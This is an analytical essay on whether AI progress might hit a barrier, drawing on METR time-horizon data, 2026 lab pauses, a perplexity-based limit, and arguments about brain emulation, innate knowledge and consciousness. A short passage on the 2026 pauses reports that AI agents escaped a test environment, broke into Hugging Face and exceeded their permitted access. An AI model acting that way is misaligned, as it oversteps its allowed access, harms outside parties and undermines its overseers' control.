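Suppose each new method in a field raises performance tenfold over two years and then yields no further gains, just as someone introduces the next. After ten years and five methods, performance has risen 100,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the graph is close to a straight line, and it doesn't show whether there is a sixth method.

Ge and colleagues think a system's horizon may be the product of its basic abilities and its skill at step-by-step reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. They estimated that basic abilities passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026, after which the horizon would level off unless there was a new breakthrough. METR's November figures show no levelling off, but the model still explains why a long exponential trend is weak evidence that it will continue.

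They also proved a theorem about k logistic curves of equal steepness that bend at regular intervals. If performance is the product of all k curves, it levels off only after the last one bends, but growth slows at each earlier bend. With three curves, the growth rate falls from 3 to 2 to 1 and then to zero, so observers get some warning. Observers get no warning if methods contribute nothing until someone invents them, because each invention can make up for the slowdown in the previous one.

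*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) fitted a separate logistic curve to each historical wave of AI development. A combination of the curves matched the data better than single curves did during transitions between waves. This is unsurprising, because a formula with more adjustable numbers usually fits past data better. A fit to past waves cannot predict when the next one will begin.

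### Plateaus with other causes

Any test with a maximum score produces an S-curve. Suppose a model's odds of answering a question correctly start at 1 to 9 and double every six months. Its scores will be 10, 18, 31, 47, 64, 78, 88 and 93 per cent. The last doubling adds less than 6 points, although the model is improving as fast as ever. If one question in ten has a wrong answer in the key, even a perfect model will stop at 90 per cent.

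METR's time horizon has no maximum in principle, but it is estimated from tasks of limited length. The collection METR used in early 2026 had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and people had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks that lasted eight hours or more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. Leaving out the publicly available tasks would have cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, a difference equal to roughly three months of progress at the usual rate. Even counting every task under 15 minutes as a success would have lowered it to 9 hours, because fewer failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50 per cent at a shorter task length. Choices like these could make progress appear to stall for a few months, or hide a real stall of that length.

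Progress can also appear to stop because each further improvement costs more. METR had AI agents work on speeding up the training of a small language model. According to The Decoder, the best agent matched people's progress per dollar only for the first $3,300 and gained little from further spending. On a graph, the agent would appear to have reached a limit, but people had already found 82 improvements to the same program.

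A chip shortage briefly delayed OpenAI's release of GPT-4.5 to most subscribers in February 2025. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had run out of graphics chips and would add tens of thousands the following week. This kind of halt is easy to recognise because it ends when the supply arrives. A shortage of electricity could last much longer, since power stations take years to build.

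### The pauses of 2026

AI companies also slowed down on purpose. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had put a two-week pause on the trial-and-error training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it held back its largest planned run of this training until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

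In late September, after more incidents in which agents exceeded their permitted access, OpenAI announced a much broader pause on training, testing and using its most capable models with tools. It also dropped the release of GPT-6 Astra's successor, which had done worse in safety tests, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

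Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown left no visible plateau at Anthropic. METR studied the company from August to October, when Amodei urged companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and found its models improving about twice as fast as before (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that Amodei's call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

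Decisions about what to release may mislead outsiders more than pauses in training do. The models behind the acceleration at Anthropic were still unreleased when METR reported, and three of them had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. A company that kept its best models private would seem to outsiders to have stalled.

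### A common limit based on perplexity

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on a first limit for their models and on what they must achieve before crossing it. For example, they might first have to develop a successor to today's monitoring systems, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of unwanted behaviour. He proposed measuring the limit partly by perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well.

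Log-perplexity is another name for the loss in the scaling laws. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which means they typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37 and 40 per cent respectively. The model that began to produce major results in mathematics scored about 0.76, which corresponds to 47 per cent. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50 per cent, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

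Altman backed the plan, and Microsoft published a score of 0.819 for one of its models, measured on OpenAI's data. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. Scores from different companies are usually not comparable, because each company uses its own test data and way of dividing text into tokens. Researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

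Perplexity would also be a poor way to detect a barrier, because reasoning at length before answering makes a model far more capable without changing its perplexity. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing that perplexity barely improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, even though models became much better at mathematics and programming over those almost three years. Anyone who tracked only perplexity would have suspected a barrier. Perplexity began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and OpenAI attributes the steep gains of 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and computing. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured perplexity.

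Perplexity also has a floor, though Pachocki says its level is unknown. He expects scores to improve more slowly near the floor, while each small improvement brings a larger increase in ability. If he is right, perplexity will level off even if models keep getting more intelligent.

### Signs that would favour a barrier

If several unrelated methods all stopped at the same level, that would be fairly strong evidence of a barrier. If three such methods were each equally likely to stop at any of ten levels, the chance of all three stopping at the same one would be 1 in 100. But today's leading models all use neural networks and learn from much of the same human text, so if they stopped at the same level, the text might be the reason. A shared stopping point for machine learning and brain emulation would be much stronger evidence. Observers would also have to rule out an agreement, because if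 companies adopt Pachocki's limit, their scores could all flatten at the same value.

If ten times more resources bring no improvement, that is weaker evidence of a barrier. It can show that one method has reached its limit, as the single-layer perceptron did, but it is little evidence about other methods. Even for one method, researchers have to work out in advance how large a gain to expect. If earlier results predict a gain of 3 per cent and the test is accurate only to 10 per cent, the test can't show whether the gain occurred.

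Failure on only one kind of task is even weaker evidence of a barrier, because it usually has a simpler explanation, such as too little training data or no way to check the answers. Average success rates can hide such failures. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, according to METR. The useful test is whether later models still fail the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 never solved three of METR's public tasks. Opus 4.6, released about three months later, always solved one of them, solved another 83 per cent of the time and still never solved the third.

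Whole fields can lag in the same way. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measurement to other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer's screen and mouse. The horizons differed greatly, but they grew exponentially at similar rates. If horizons double every seven months, a field where they are 100 times shorter is less than four years behind. A barrier would become a serious possibility if horizons in one field stayed flat for years, even though developers were trying hard to lengthen them, while those in other fields kept growing.

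The strongest sign of a barrier would be a theory that had predicted where progress would stop. That is how physicists know that nothing can be accelerated past the speed of light.

### How physics established its limits

According to Einstein's theory of 1905, an object of mass m moving at speed v has the kinetic energy

(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1)mc²,

where c is the speed of light. This grows without limit as v approaches c, so no finite amount of energy is enough to reach it. In 1964 the physicist William Bertozzi tested the prediction with electrons at MIT. When he raised their energy tenfold, from 1.5 to 15 million electronvolts, Newton's formula predicted that they would travel about 3.2 times as fast. Their speed rose by only a few per cent, from about 96 per cent of the speed of light to almost 100 per cent. Bertozzi also measured the heat where some of the beams stopped, to confirm that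 the electrons really carried the extra energy.

His experiment resembles the test with ten times more resources, but it was convincing because the theory had predicted the ceiling, and how the results would approach it, almost 60 years earlier. Without the theory, a sceptic could have blamed the ceiling on the accelerator.

Perpetual motion has a longer history. The French Academy of Sciences stopped examining proposals for such machines in 1775, after many failures but decades before physicists established the conservation of energy. The Academy was right, but repeated failure alone could not rule out a clever design that nobody had tried. In 1824 the engineer Sadi Carnot found an argument that covered every possible design of heat engine. No engine working between a hot and a cold reservoir can turn a larger share of the heat into work than

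1 − T_cold/T_hot,

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For 500 and 300 kelvin the limit is 40 per cent. If someone built a better engine, it could drive an ideal engine in reverse, return all the heat to the hot reservoir and have work left over, which would amount to perpetual motion.

An engineer whose engine reaches 38 per cent efficiency therefore knows that it is close to a barrier, not just to the limit of one design. No theory of intelligence provides a comparable figure. Penrose's argument and van Rooij's theorem are meant to cover methods nobody has invented yet, as Carnot's theorem does, but neither gives a level of performance at which machines will stop improving. Landauer's bound gives an exact number, but for the minimum energy that computing requires, not for intelligence.

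### What the data of late 2026 can exclude

The data rule out a general halt in computer-based work that a program can score. They also make a nearby ceiling unlikely. If the growth of METR's horizon had slowed by less than a fifth, then on a logistic curve the horizon would be less than a fifth of its ceiling. A 40-hour horizon would then mean a ceiling above 200 hours, or five working weeks. If growth instead stays exponential until halfway to the ceiling, as in Sandberg's example, the ceiling could be as low as 80 hours. METR's latest estimates suggest that growth has sped up, but they can't rule out an abrupt stop, which would give no warning.

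Part of the recent acceleration may also be misleading, because METR compares it with progress from 2023 to 2025, which METR acknowledges may have been unusually slow, as Infobae reports. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, Anthropic did not allow METR to publish the company's assessment of its progress on fundamental algorithms, as opposed to better training methods. Outsiders would need that assessment to judge whether another S-curve has begun.

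The data are much weaker for ordinary work. Tests favour clear-cut tasks, as Naam notes, so a stall in messier work could go unnoticed while test scores kept rising. Nobody can yet tell whether models will become reliable enough to work unchecked. METR (2026) estimates that measuring the length of task a model completes 99 per cent of the time would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, and that far fewer than 1 per cent of those tasks could contain errors. METR's whole collection in early 2026 was smaller than that. For brain emulation there is no curve to fit, since nobody has yet emulated even a worm.

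## What a stall would show about human minds

Most kinds of AI stall wouldn't show that the human mind has something machines can never have. Many people would conclude that it does if AI stopped improving for decades, and they could be right. What a stall would show about people depends on which route had stopped, how far it had got, and whether the other route still worked.

### Chalmers's case that a brain can be copied

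In his 2010 paper on the singularity, Chalmers gives a short argument that emulation can produce human-level AI.

1. The human brain is a machine, a complex system whose parts interact according to laws.
2. People will eventually have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. An emulation of it would be a human-level AI.

He supports the first premise with an observation from biology, that every other organ appears to be a machine in this sense. He bases the second on the claim that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes. The third is nearly true by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone.

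Penrose and Dreyfus denied that a computer could do what the brain does. Chalmers replies that an AI doesn't have to be an ordinary computer and could use the same physical process as the brain. He takes most seriously the objection that the brain is not entirely a machine. René Descartes believed that a non-physical mind acts on the body, and if he was right, it might be impossible to copy or build that mind. Chalmers is sympathetic to the idea that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence that anything non-physical moves neurons, though he doesn't consider the question entirely settled.

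Chalmers also separates obstacles of capacity from obstacles of motivation. People might be unable to build superhuman AI because no such intelligence is possible, because they aren't clever enough to design it, or because each improvement leads to a smaller one. Or they might be able to build it but choose not to. He thought motivation was the most likely obstacle. But when he discussed this at the US military academy at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that their government would not block such research, because it would fear that another country would succeed first.

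A stall that people choose, like the pauses of 2026, shows only what they want or fear. Even a stall caused by limits on what machines can do may have a fairly ordinary explanation. For example, Chalmers considers the possibility that machines will keep improving at programming but not at other things. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. If machines remained superb at mathematics and poor at judgement for decades, that would suggest that the pattern in people comes from how brains develop rather than from the tasks themselves. This would interest psychologists, but it would give no reason to think that judgement is beyond computation.

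### Six possible outcomes

The table shows what each outcome would suggest if the emulation ran on a digital computer.

| Outcome | Likeliest explanation | What it would suggest about human minds | Evidence for something non-computable or non-physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning stops below human level, but emulation works | Training misses something in the brain's structure | Intelligence is computable but needs a good starting structure or way of learning | Strong evidence against |
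| Emulation fails at one level of detail but works at a finer one | The coarser model left out something important | Which details of the brain matter | Strong evidence against |
| Emulation fails with all known physical detail included | Errors in the model or, if there are none, a gap in physics | Known physics does not fully explain thought | Strong evidence for, once researchers have excluded errors |
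| Machine learning succeeds, but emulation fails | Brains are too hard to measure | Intelligent work does not require the brain's methods | Weak evidence against |
| Both reach human level and stop | Both copy people, or nobody can recognise better answers | People may be near a general maximum | Strong evidence against |
| Money, energy or data run out | Cost | Brains are cheap to run and teach | Almost none |

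If machine learning stalled but a brain emulation worked, researchers could experiment on a program with human intelligence. They could switch off its features one at a time to find which ones human learning depends on, then build those into other systems. The stall might not last long after that, but experimenting on a copy of a person would raise serious ethical objections.

A brain model's failure at one level of detail is harder to interpret than the table suggests. Suppose a model of neurons and synapses fails, and a second model that also includes chemical signals works. The signals may have made the difference, but the second model may also have used better measurements of the synapses. To find out, researchers would have to remove the chemical signals from the second model and test it again.

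Aeroplanes fly faster than any bird, but nobody has built a working copy of a sparrow, muscle by muscle. The lack of a copy doesn't mean that sparrows use a mysterious force. Similarly, if machine learning led to superhuman AI while every attempt to emulate a brain failed, brains might still work in some uncomputable way, but intelligent behaviour would no longer be a reason to think so.

If both routes stopped at human level, there would be two simpler explanations than a general limit on intelligence, which would lie exactly there only by a striking coincidence. The first is that both routes start from people, since one trains a model on human work and the other copies a human brain. The second is that examiners have trouble recognising an answer better than any they could give themselves, unless they can check it, as they can in mathematics. Chalmers adds that some ways of producing intelligence,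 such as ordinary reproduction, can't easily be extended, and emulation may be one of them.

### Emulation with all the physics included

Only the third outcome in the table would be strong evidence of something special in the brain, and researchers would first have to define failure carefully. An emulation would fail if it couldn't think like any person at all, even though every particle in it obeyed the known laws. Behaving differently from its original wouldn't count as failure, because any emulation would soon do that, just as two runs of the same weather model diverge when their starting conditions differ slightly.

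If the model contained no mistakes, there would then be three possible explanations. Physicists might have missed a law that a computer could simulate. They might have missed one that no computer can simulate, as Penrose believes. Or something non-physical might influence the brain.

If a non-physical mind raises someone's arm, an ion channel must open or a molecule must move somewhere in the brain, contrary to the laws of physics. Researchers could look for such an event in a small piece of living tissue, without emulating anything. Neuroscientists have studied ion channels in detail for decades and haven't reported one, though they have examined only a tiny fraction of what happens in a working brain.

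Probably no one will ever observe this outcome in a whole brain, because simulating every particle is far beyond any ordinary computer. An emulation project that failed would almost certainly have left out most of the physical detail, so its failure would not be strong evidence for a special process.

### A Bayesian example

Bayes's theorem shows how much each outcome should change someone's mind. Let H be the hypothesis that human intelligence depends on a process in the brain that no computer can reproduce. For some piece of evidence E,

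odds of H after E = odds of H before E × (probability of E if H is true ÷ probability of E if H is false).

Every probability in this example is an assumption. Suppose someone initially thinks H is 5 per cent likely, or odds of 1 to 19.

| Evidence | Assumed probability if H is true | Assumed probability if H is false | Ratio | New probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning stays below human level for 20 years | 80% | 40% | 2 | 10% |
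| Machine learning reaches human level within 20 years | 20% | 60% | 1/3 | 2% |
| An emulation of neurons and synapses fails | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 8% |
| One team's emulation with all known physical detail fails | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 9% |
| The same failure persists after many teams have excluded errors | 95% | 1% | 95 | 83% |

The last two rows differ only in how likely the failure would be if H were false. A first attempt at something so complicated would probably contain mistakes, so its failure is weak evidence. Failure is strong evidence only when other explanations for it are very unlikely.

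The 1 per cent in the last row must also include the chance that physicists have missed a law that a computer could simulate. If that figure is really 5 per cent, the ratio falls to 19 and the new probability to 50 per cent. The starting belief also matters, because someone who began with a 0.1 per cent belief in H would reach only about 9 per cent after the evidence in the last row.

Multiplying the ratios for several stalls wrongly treats the stalls as independent. A collapse in research funding, for instance, could stop both machine learning and emulation, and the two failures together would then provide no more evidence about the brain than one alone.

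### Learning from little data

The most measurable difference between people and language models is how much language they need to learn from. Children hear about 50 million words by the age of five, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 220,000 times as many.

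*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) made a similar comparison with the video game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. After 924 hours of play, DeepMind's game-playing network scored less than a tenth as much as a professional who had practised for about two hours. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play and matched the professional's score within 20 minutes. People could also take on a new goal immediately, such as getting the lowest possible score, while the network would have needed retraining.

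One reviewer objected that people come to a new game with years of experience, while the network starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. People learn quickly because they already understand a good deal about objects and about what other people want, and they use this knowledge to build a model of how the game works.

If only brains could learn from few examples, machines should stall wherever examples are scarce. Results on new games no longer fit that prediction well. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels in the ARC-AGI-3 games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The test software partly caused some earlier failures. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning, and condensing long histories, raised its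 score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

But Astra had already trained on an enormous amount of data. It may now learn a new game as efficiently as an adult does, but that doesn't show it could learn a first language as efficiently as a child does.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, tests this by limiting language models to 10 million or 100 million words of training text. A common test uses pairs of sentences such as "the dogs near the gate bark" and "the dogs near the gate barks", and counts how often a model gives the correct one the higher probability. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Bazin and colleagues report that the best model scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million, compared with about 90 per cent for people.

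The models do much worse on the constructions that linguists consider hardest to learn from examples. To turn "the boy who is smiling is tall" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front. A learner that moved the first "is" instead would say "is the boy who smiling is tall?" Models trained on less than 100 million words hardly beat chance on these questions, and more text didn't help. Many of the models also went through the same text several times, in some cases ten, which gave them an unfair advantage over children.

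Children may also get better at learning over time. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) found that children learn more from each unit of language than from the one before, while language models do not, even when they train on speech addressed to children.

*Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* found that even a model trained on about as much language as a child receives can predict people's brain activity during language processing. Word counts leave out everything a child sees, touches and does. *Baby Scale* (2026) lists the models' design, training method and type of data as likely causes of the gap between models and children.

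Bazin and colleagues conclude that these experiments neither prove nor disprove that children need inborn knowledge of grammar. If machine learning stalled for lack of data, the most likely explanation would be that children have a better learning method or a better starting point. Both could be computable, and a sufficiently accurate emulation of the brain would include them.

### Innate knowledge

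The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that children hear too little speech to work out grammar without inborn constraints on what a language can be. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has proposed a broader set of inborn systems, which she calls core knowledge, for reasoning about objects, number, space and other people's actions. In a 1985 experiment by Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman, five-month-old infants looked longer when a screen seemed to swing through a box hidden behind it than when the box stopped it. The infants apparently expected the hidden box to still be there and to still be solid.

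Gary Marcus has long argued that AI needs similar built-in knowledge. On his view, networks that start with almost none will stop improving, however much data they get, until engineers build in the right structure. Lake and colleagues agree that early knowledge matters but leave open whether infants are born with it or learn it quickly.

DeepMind's best Go program seemed to be a counterexample because it learned without any human games. Marcus replied in 2018 that its designers had built in the rules and a method for searching through possible moves. ARC-AGI-3 is a more direct test, since its designers tried to make core knowledge the only knowledge a player needs (*ARC-AGI-3* (2026)). Scores on it rose steeply between March and September 2026. Language models start with almost nothing built in about objects or agents, so Astra probably learned most of what it needed. Innate knowledge may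 explain why children learn so quickly, even if learning is possible without it.

Anything innate must also be fairly compact. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, which take up roughly 750 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. Llama 3's training text, at about four bytes per token, was 80,000 times larger than the whole genome. Evolution therefore can't have given children a large store of facts. It could have given them a few useful assumptions and a good learning rule, which engineers might discover too.

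### A living body with needs

Hubert Dreyfus thought that intelligence depends on having a body, and the philosopher Evan Thompson argued in *Mind in Life* (2007) that minds grow out of the way living things keep themselves alive. In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues use similar ideas to argue against human-like AI.

Jaeger and colleagues begin with the problem of deciding what is relevant. Water is like thick syrup to a tiny paramecium, while a porpoise has to deal with currents and drag. What is relevant in the water depends on the organism and what it needs to do. An organism has needs because it will die if it stops maintaining itself. An algorithm has no needs of its own, and it works in a "small world" whose possibilities its programmers have already defined, explicitly or implicitly. They conclude that no algorithm can turn a vague situation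 into a well-defined problem, which every organism must do before it can reason. They call it a "pipe dream" to hope that purely algorithmic systems will think and act like people.

If they are right, both routes should stall on open-ended work as long as they rely on digital computers. The 2026 experiment on open-ended research fits this prediction, since AI agents did the engineering well but never fundamentally changed course. But Astra worked out the goal in most of the ARC-AGI-3 games, which don't tell players what it is. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that a computer game is still a small world with fixed rules. However, they could say the same of any task that a program performs, because its possibilities would always have been defined "implicitly". Their view would then be compatible with any success by AI, so a stall couldn't give it much support.

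Jaeger and colleagues also accept that a computer can simulate a living process approximately, and object only to the claim that the process is itself a computation. An engineer might need only a good enough approximation. A simulated animal would not really be in danger of starving, but its simulated hunger might still make it search for food as effectively as a real hungry animal. Jaeger and colleagues would have to show that the difference between real and simulated need affects what a system can do. Even if life were essential, engineers might eventually build machines that have to maintain themselves to survive, or combine computers with living cells.

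### Consciousness

In his best-known argument, published in 1980, John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce replies that look like a native speaker's. Searle argued that the man understands nothing, so running the right program is not enough for understanding. He compared simulating a mind on a computer to simulating a storm, which doesn't make anyone wet.

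The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a related view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He challenges the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He therefore thinks AI is unlikely to become conscious on its present path, though more plausibly so as it becomes more like a brain or a living thing. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* explains that some neurons interact with the body's metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to simulate metabolism too.

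Kleiner replies in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Others reject the comparison with a storm. One argument in *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* is that a simulated calculator really does add numbers, so if consciousness is more like adding than like rain, simulating it produces it. The storm comparison doesn't show which it is more like.

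Neither Searle's view nor Seth's implies a stall in what AI can do. The man in Searle's Chinese room gives perfect answers, and a machine could be superhuman at nearly all cognitive work without feeling anything. A lack of consciousness would limit AI only if consciousness let brains do something that no unconscious process could do as well, and nobody has identified such a task.

Even a successful brain emulation would not show whether a pattern of causes is enough for a mind. Suppose an emulation of a person says that it feels pain. Anyone who thinks such a pattern is enough would expect it to say so. Seth could expect the same, because an accurate copy of the brain processes that make a person say "it hurts" will produce those words whether or not anything hurts. The report is equally likely on either view (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it supports neither. A stall would be just as uninformative,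 because a machine that can't plan a research project might still feel pain, as many animals presumably do.

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons a few at a time with devices that send the same signals, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the finished brain isn't conscious, experience must have either vanished at one replacement or faded slowly while the person went on sincerely describing bright colours. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would probably survive. Seth could answer that no device would send exactly the same signals unless it were also alive. Even if surgeons carried out the procedure, observers would see only that the person's behaviour stayed the same.

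### Learning from other people

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people's ability to learn from each other sets them apart more than their individual intelligence does. His examples include the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate nardoo, a fern that local people knew how to prepare safely, but they didn't prepare it the same way, and they weakened and died. They were as intelligent as the people around them but lacked knowledge that no one person had worked out alone.

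Experiments with young children support the same conclusion. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees and to children aged two and a half. The children were far better than the chimpanzees at learning a solution by watching someone else, but not much better at problems about space, quantity and causes.

If Henrich is right, an isolated machine should stall even if its design is excellent. An emulation of a newborn's brain that never met anyone would presumably grow up without language, and the cause would not be a flaw in the emulation. Language models have access to a large part of human culture through writing, and their success suggests that much of human ability is available in that record. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) points out that children need lessons to learn writing but acquire speech without them. A model that starts from text therefore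 learns from a cultural product rather than through the ability that evolved in people.

A machine that could only repeat what people have written down would stop near the limits of that record. The mathematics of 2026 is good evidence that machines can go further, at least where a computer can check the results. Machines also have an advantage in passing on what they learn, because engineers can copy a trained model in the time it takes to copy a file, while a person needs years to teach someone else a skill. But copying a model doesn't settle which discoveries are worth keeping, and people have relied on centuries of trial and error to find that out.

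### What progress already counts against

If a long stall is evidence for a special process, the absence of a stall must be evidence against it. In the Bayesian example, 20 years without human-level AI raises the probability of H from 5 to 10 per cent, so reaching human level in that time must lower it, in this case to about 2 per cent. The rise and the fall cancel exactly when each is weighted by how likely that outcome was beforehand.

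Machines haven't reached human level, so the update from 5 to 2 per cent isn't yet justified. But smaller successes already count against some specific claims. AI systems that solve research-level mathematics problems make it harder to believe that mathematical insight needs an uncomputable process. Programs that work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games weaken the claim that only a living thing can make sense of a new situation. Dreyfus's claim that intelligence needs a body has become less plausible for language, because models without bodies can correctly interpret sentences about playpens and toy boxes.

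People who believe in a special feature can respond by locating it in whatever machines still do badly, such as choosing a worthwhile research question or learning a job over several months. That is reasonable if they say in advance what machines will fail to do, and for how long. For example, someone who thinks children's learning requires a process no computer can reproduce could predict that no model will ever master English question formation from 50 million words heard once. A single success would refute that prediction, and engineers attempt a similar task every year in the BabyLM Challenge.
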